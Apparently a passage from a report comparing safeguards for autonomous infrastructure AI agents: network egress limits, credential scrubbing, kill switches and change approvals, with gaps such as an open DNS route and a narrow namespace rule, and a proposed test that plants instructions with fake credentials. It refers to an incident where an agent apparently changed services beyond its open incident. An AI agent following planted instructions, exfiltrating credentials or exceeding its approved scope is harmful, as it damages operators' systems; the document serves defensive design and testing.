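| Design | Egress restriction | Scrubbing | Kill switch | Evidence |
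|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes reference architecture | Default deny with an allowlist | Tools redact logs before returning them | One rehearsed action | Proposal without measurements |
| Microsoft's redesign | Default deny outside the virtual machine | Internal pilot | Not described | A year in production and four reported failures, but no rates |
| Azure SRE Agent documentation | Optional | Not described | Stop operation | Commercial product; no test results given |
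| Google's account | Not described | Not described | "Red Button" | Use in thousands of incidents, but no stop latency |

Microsoft's engineers describe a default-deny egress boundary, but its documentation lists unrestricted internet access as the default mode and recommends it only for short-term development and testing without sensitive data. Customers have to select a stricter mode themselves, but one who read only the engineers' account could wrongly assume that a new agent starts with a closed network.

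Podala Narasimha's agents can reach only a DNS resolver, one model provider and a gateway, which passes their requests to separate tool servers. Those servers hold the cluster's credentials, so the agents have no direct route to it. But the paper's sample network policy allows lookups of any domain name, which leaves open the DNS route that the retailer closed. An operator who copies the policy should replace that entry with a list of permitted names.

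Scrubbing is the least developed of the three controls. The reference architecture calls for it in the tools that read logs, but gives no detection method or test. Microsoft claims in its documentation that its handling of credentials makes stealing them "structurally impossible", but this can apply only to the credentials it issues to the agent, because a log or configuration file can still contain others. The engineers acknowledge this gap and are piloting a scrubber to address it.

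The kill switches differ in how they treat work in progress. To stop an agent, an operator following the reference architecture revokes its identity, reduces it to zero copies, cuts its network and ends its sessions at the gateway. Podala Narasimha argues that revoking the identity would be enough, because the agent has no other way to act. Revocation would block new requests, but the two rollouts in the retailer's incident would have continued. Google's Red Button comes closest to what the retailer's engineer needed, because it lets engineers pause every agent action in progress as well as block new ones. Microsoft's reference page for the Stop operation doesn't cover what happens to unfinished actions.

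All four designs also limit which permitted changes an agent can make on its own, which might have prevented most of the damage in the retailer's incident. The reference architecture requires approval for restarts in production. Microsoft's engineers say every change currently needs approval, although the documentation also describes an autonomous mode. Google's software checks that each action relates to an open incident. Only the checkout service had an open incident, so the agent's changes to other services would probably have failed that check.

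Podala Narasimha adds a second barrier at the API server, which rejects dangerous changes even if the gateway lets them through. The sample rule covers only accounts in the agents' namespace, but the tool servers make the changes under accounts in a different namespace. The full architecture includes both namespaces, so an operator has to extend the sample rule to cover the tool servers' accounts before using it.

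The evidence is most limited for the controls themselves. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents, but it grades their diagnoses and proposed repairs, not the Red Button. Microsoft's four failures are useful because they happened to a real agent, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without the number of runs.

Podala Narasimha proposes a better test, which is to switch off the outer layers one at a time and confirm that the next layer prevents the harm alone. The retailer could do this in its test environment with fake passwords and an outside server it controls. It would plant the same instructions in four runs, the first with all three controls on and each of the others with a different control removed, and compare the results with the invented results in the table.
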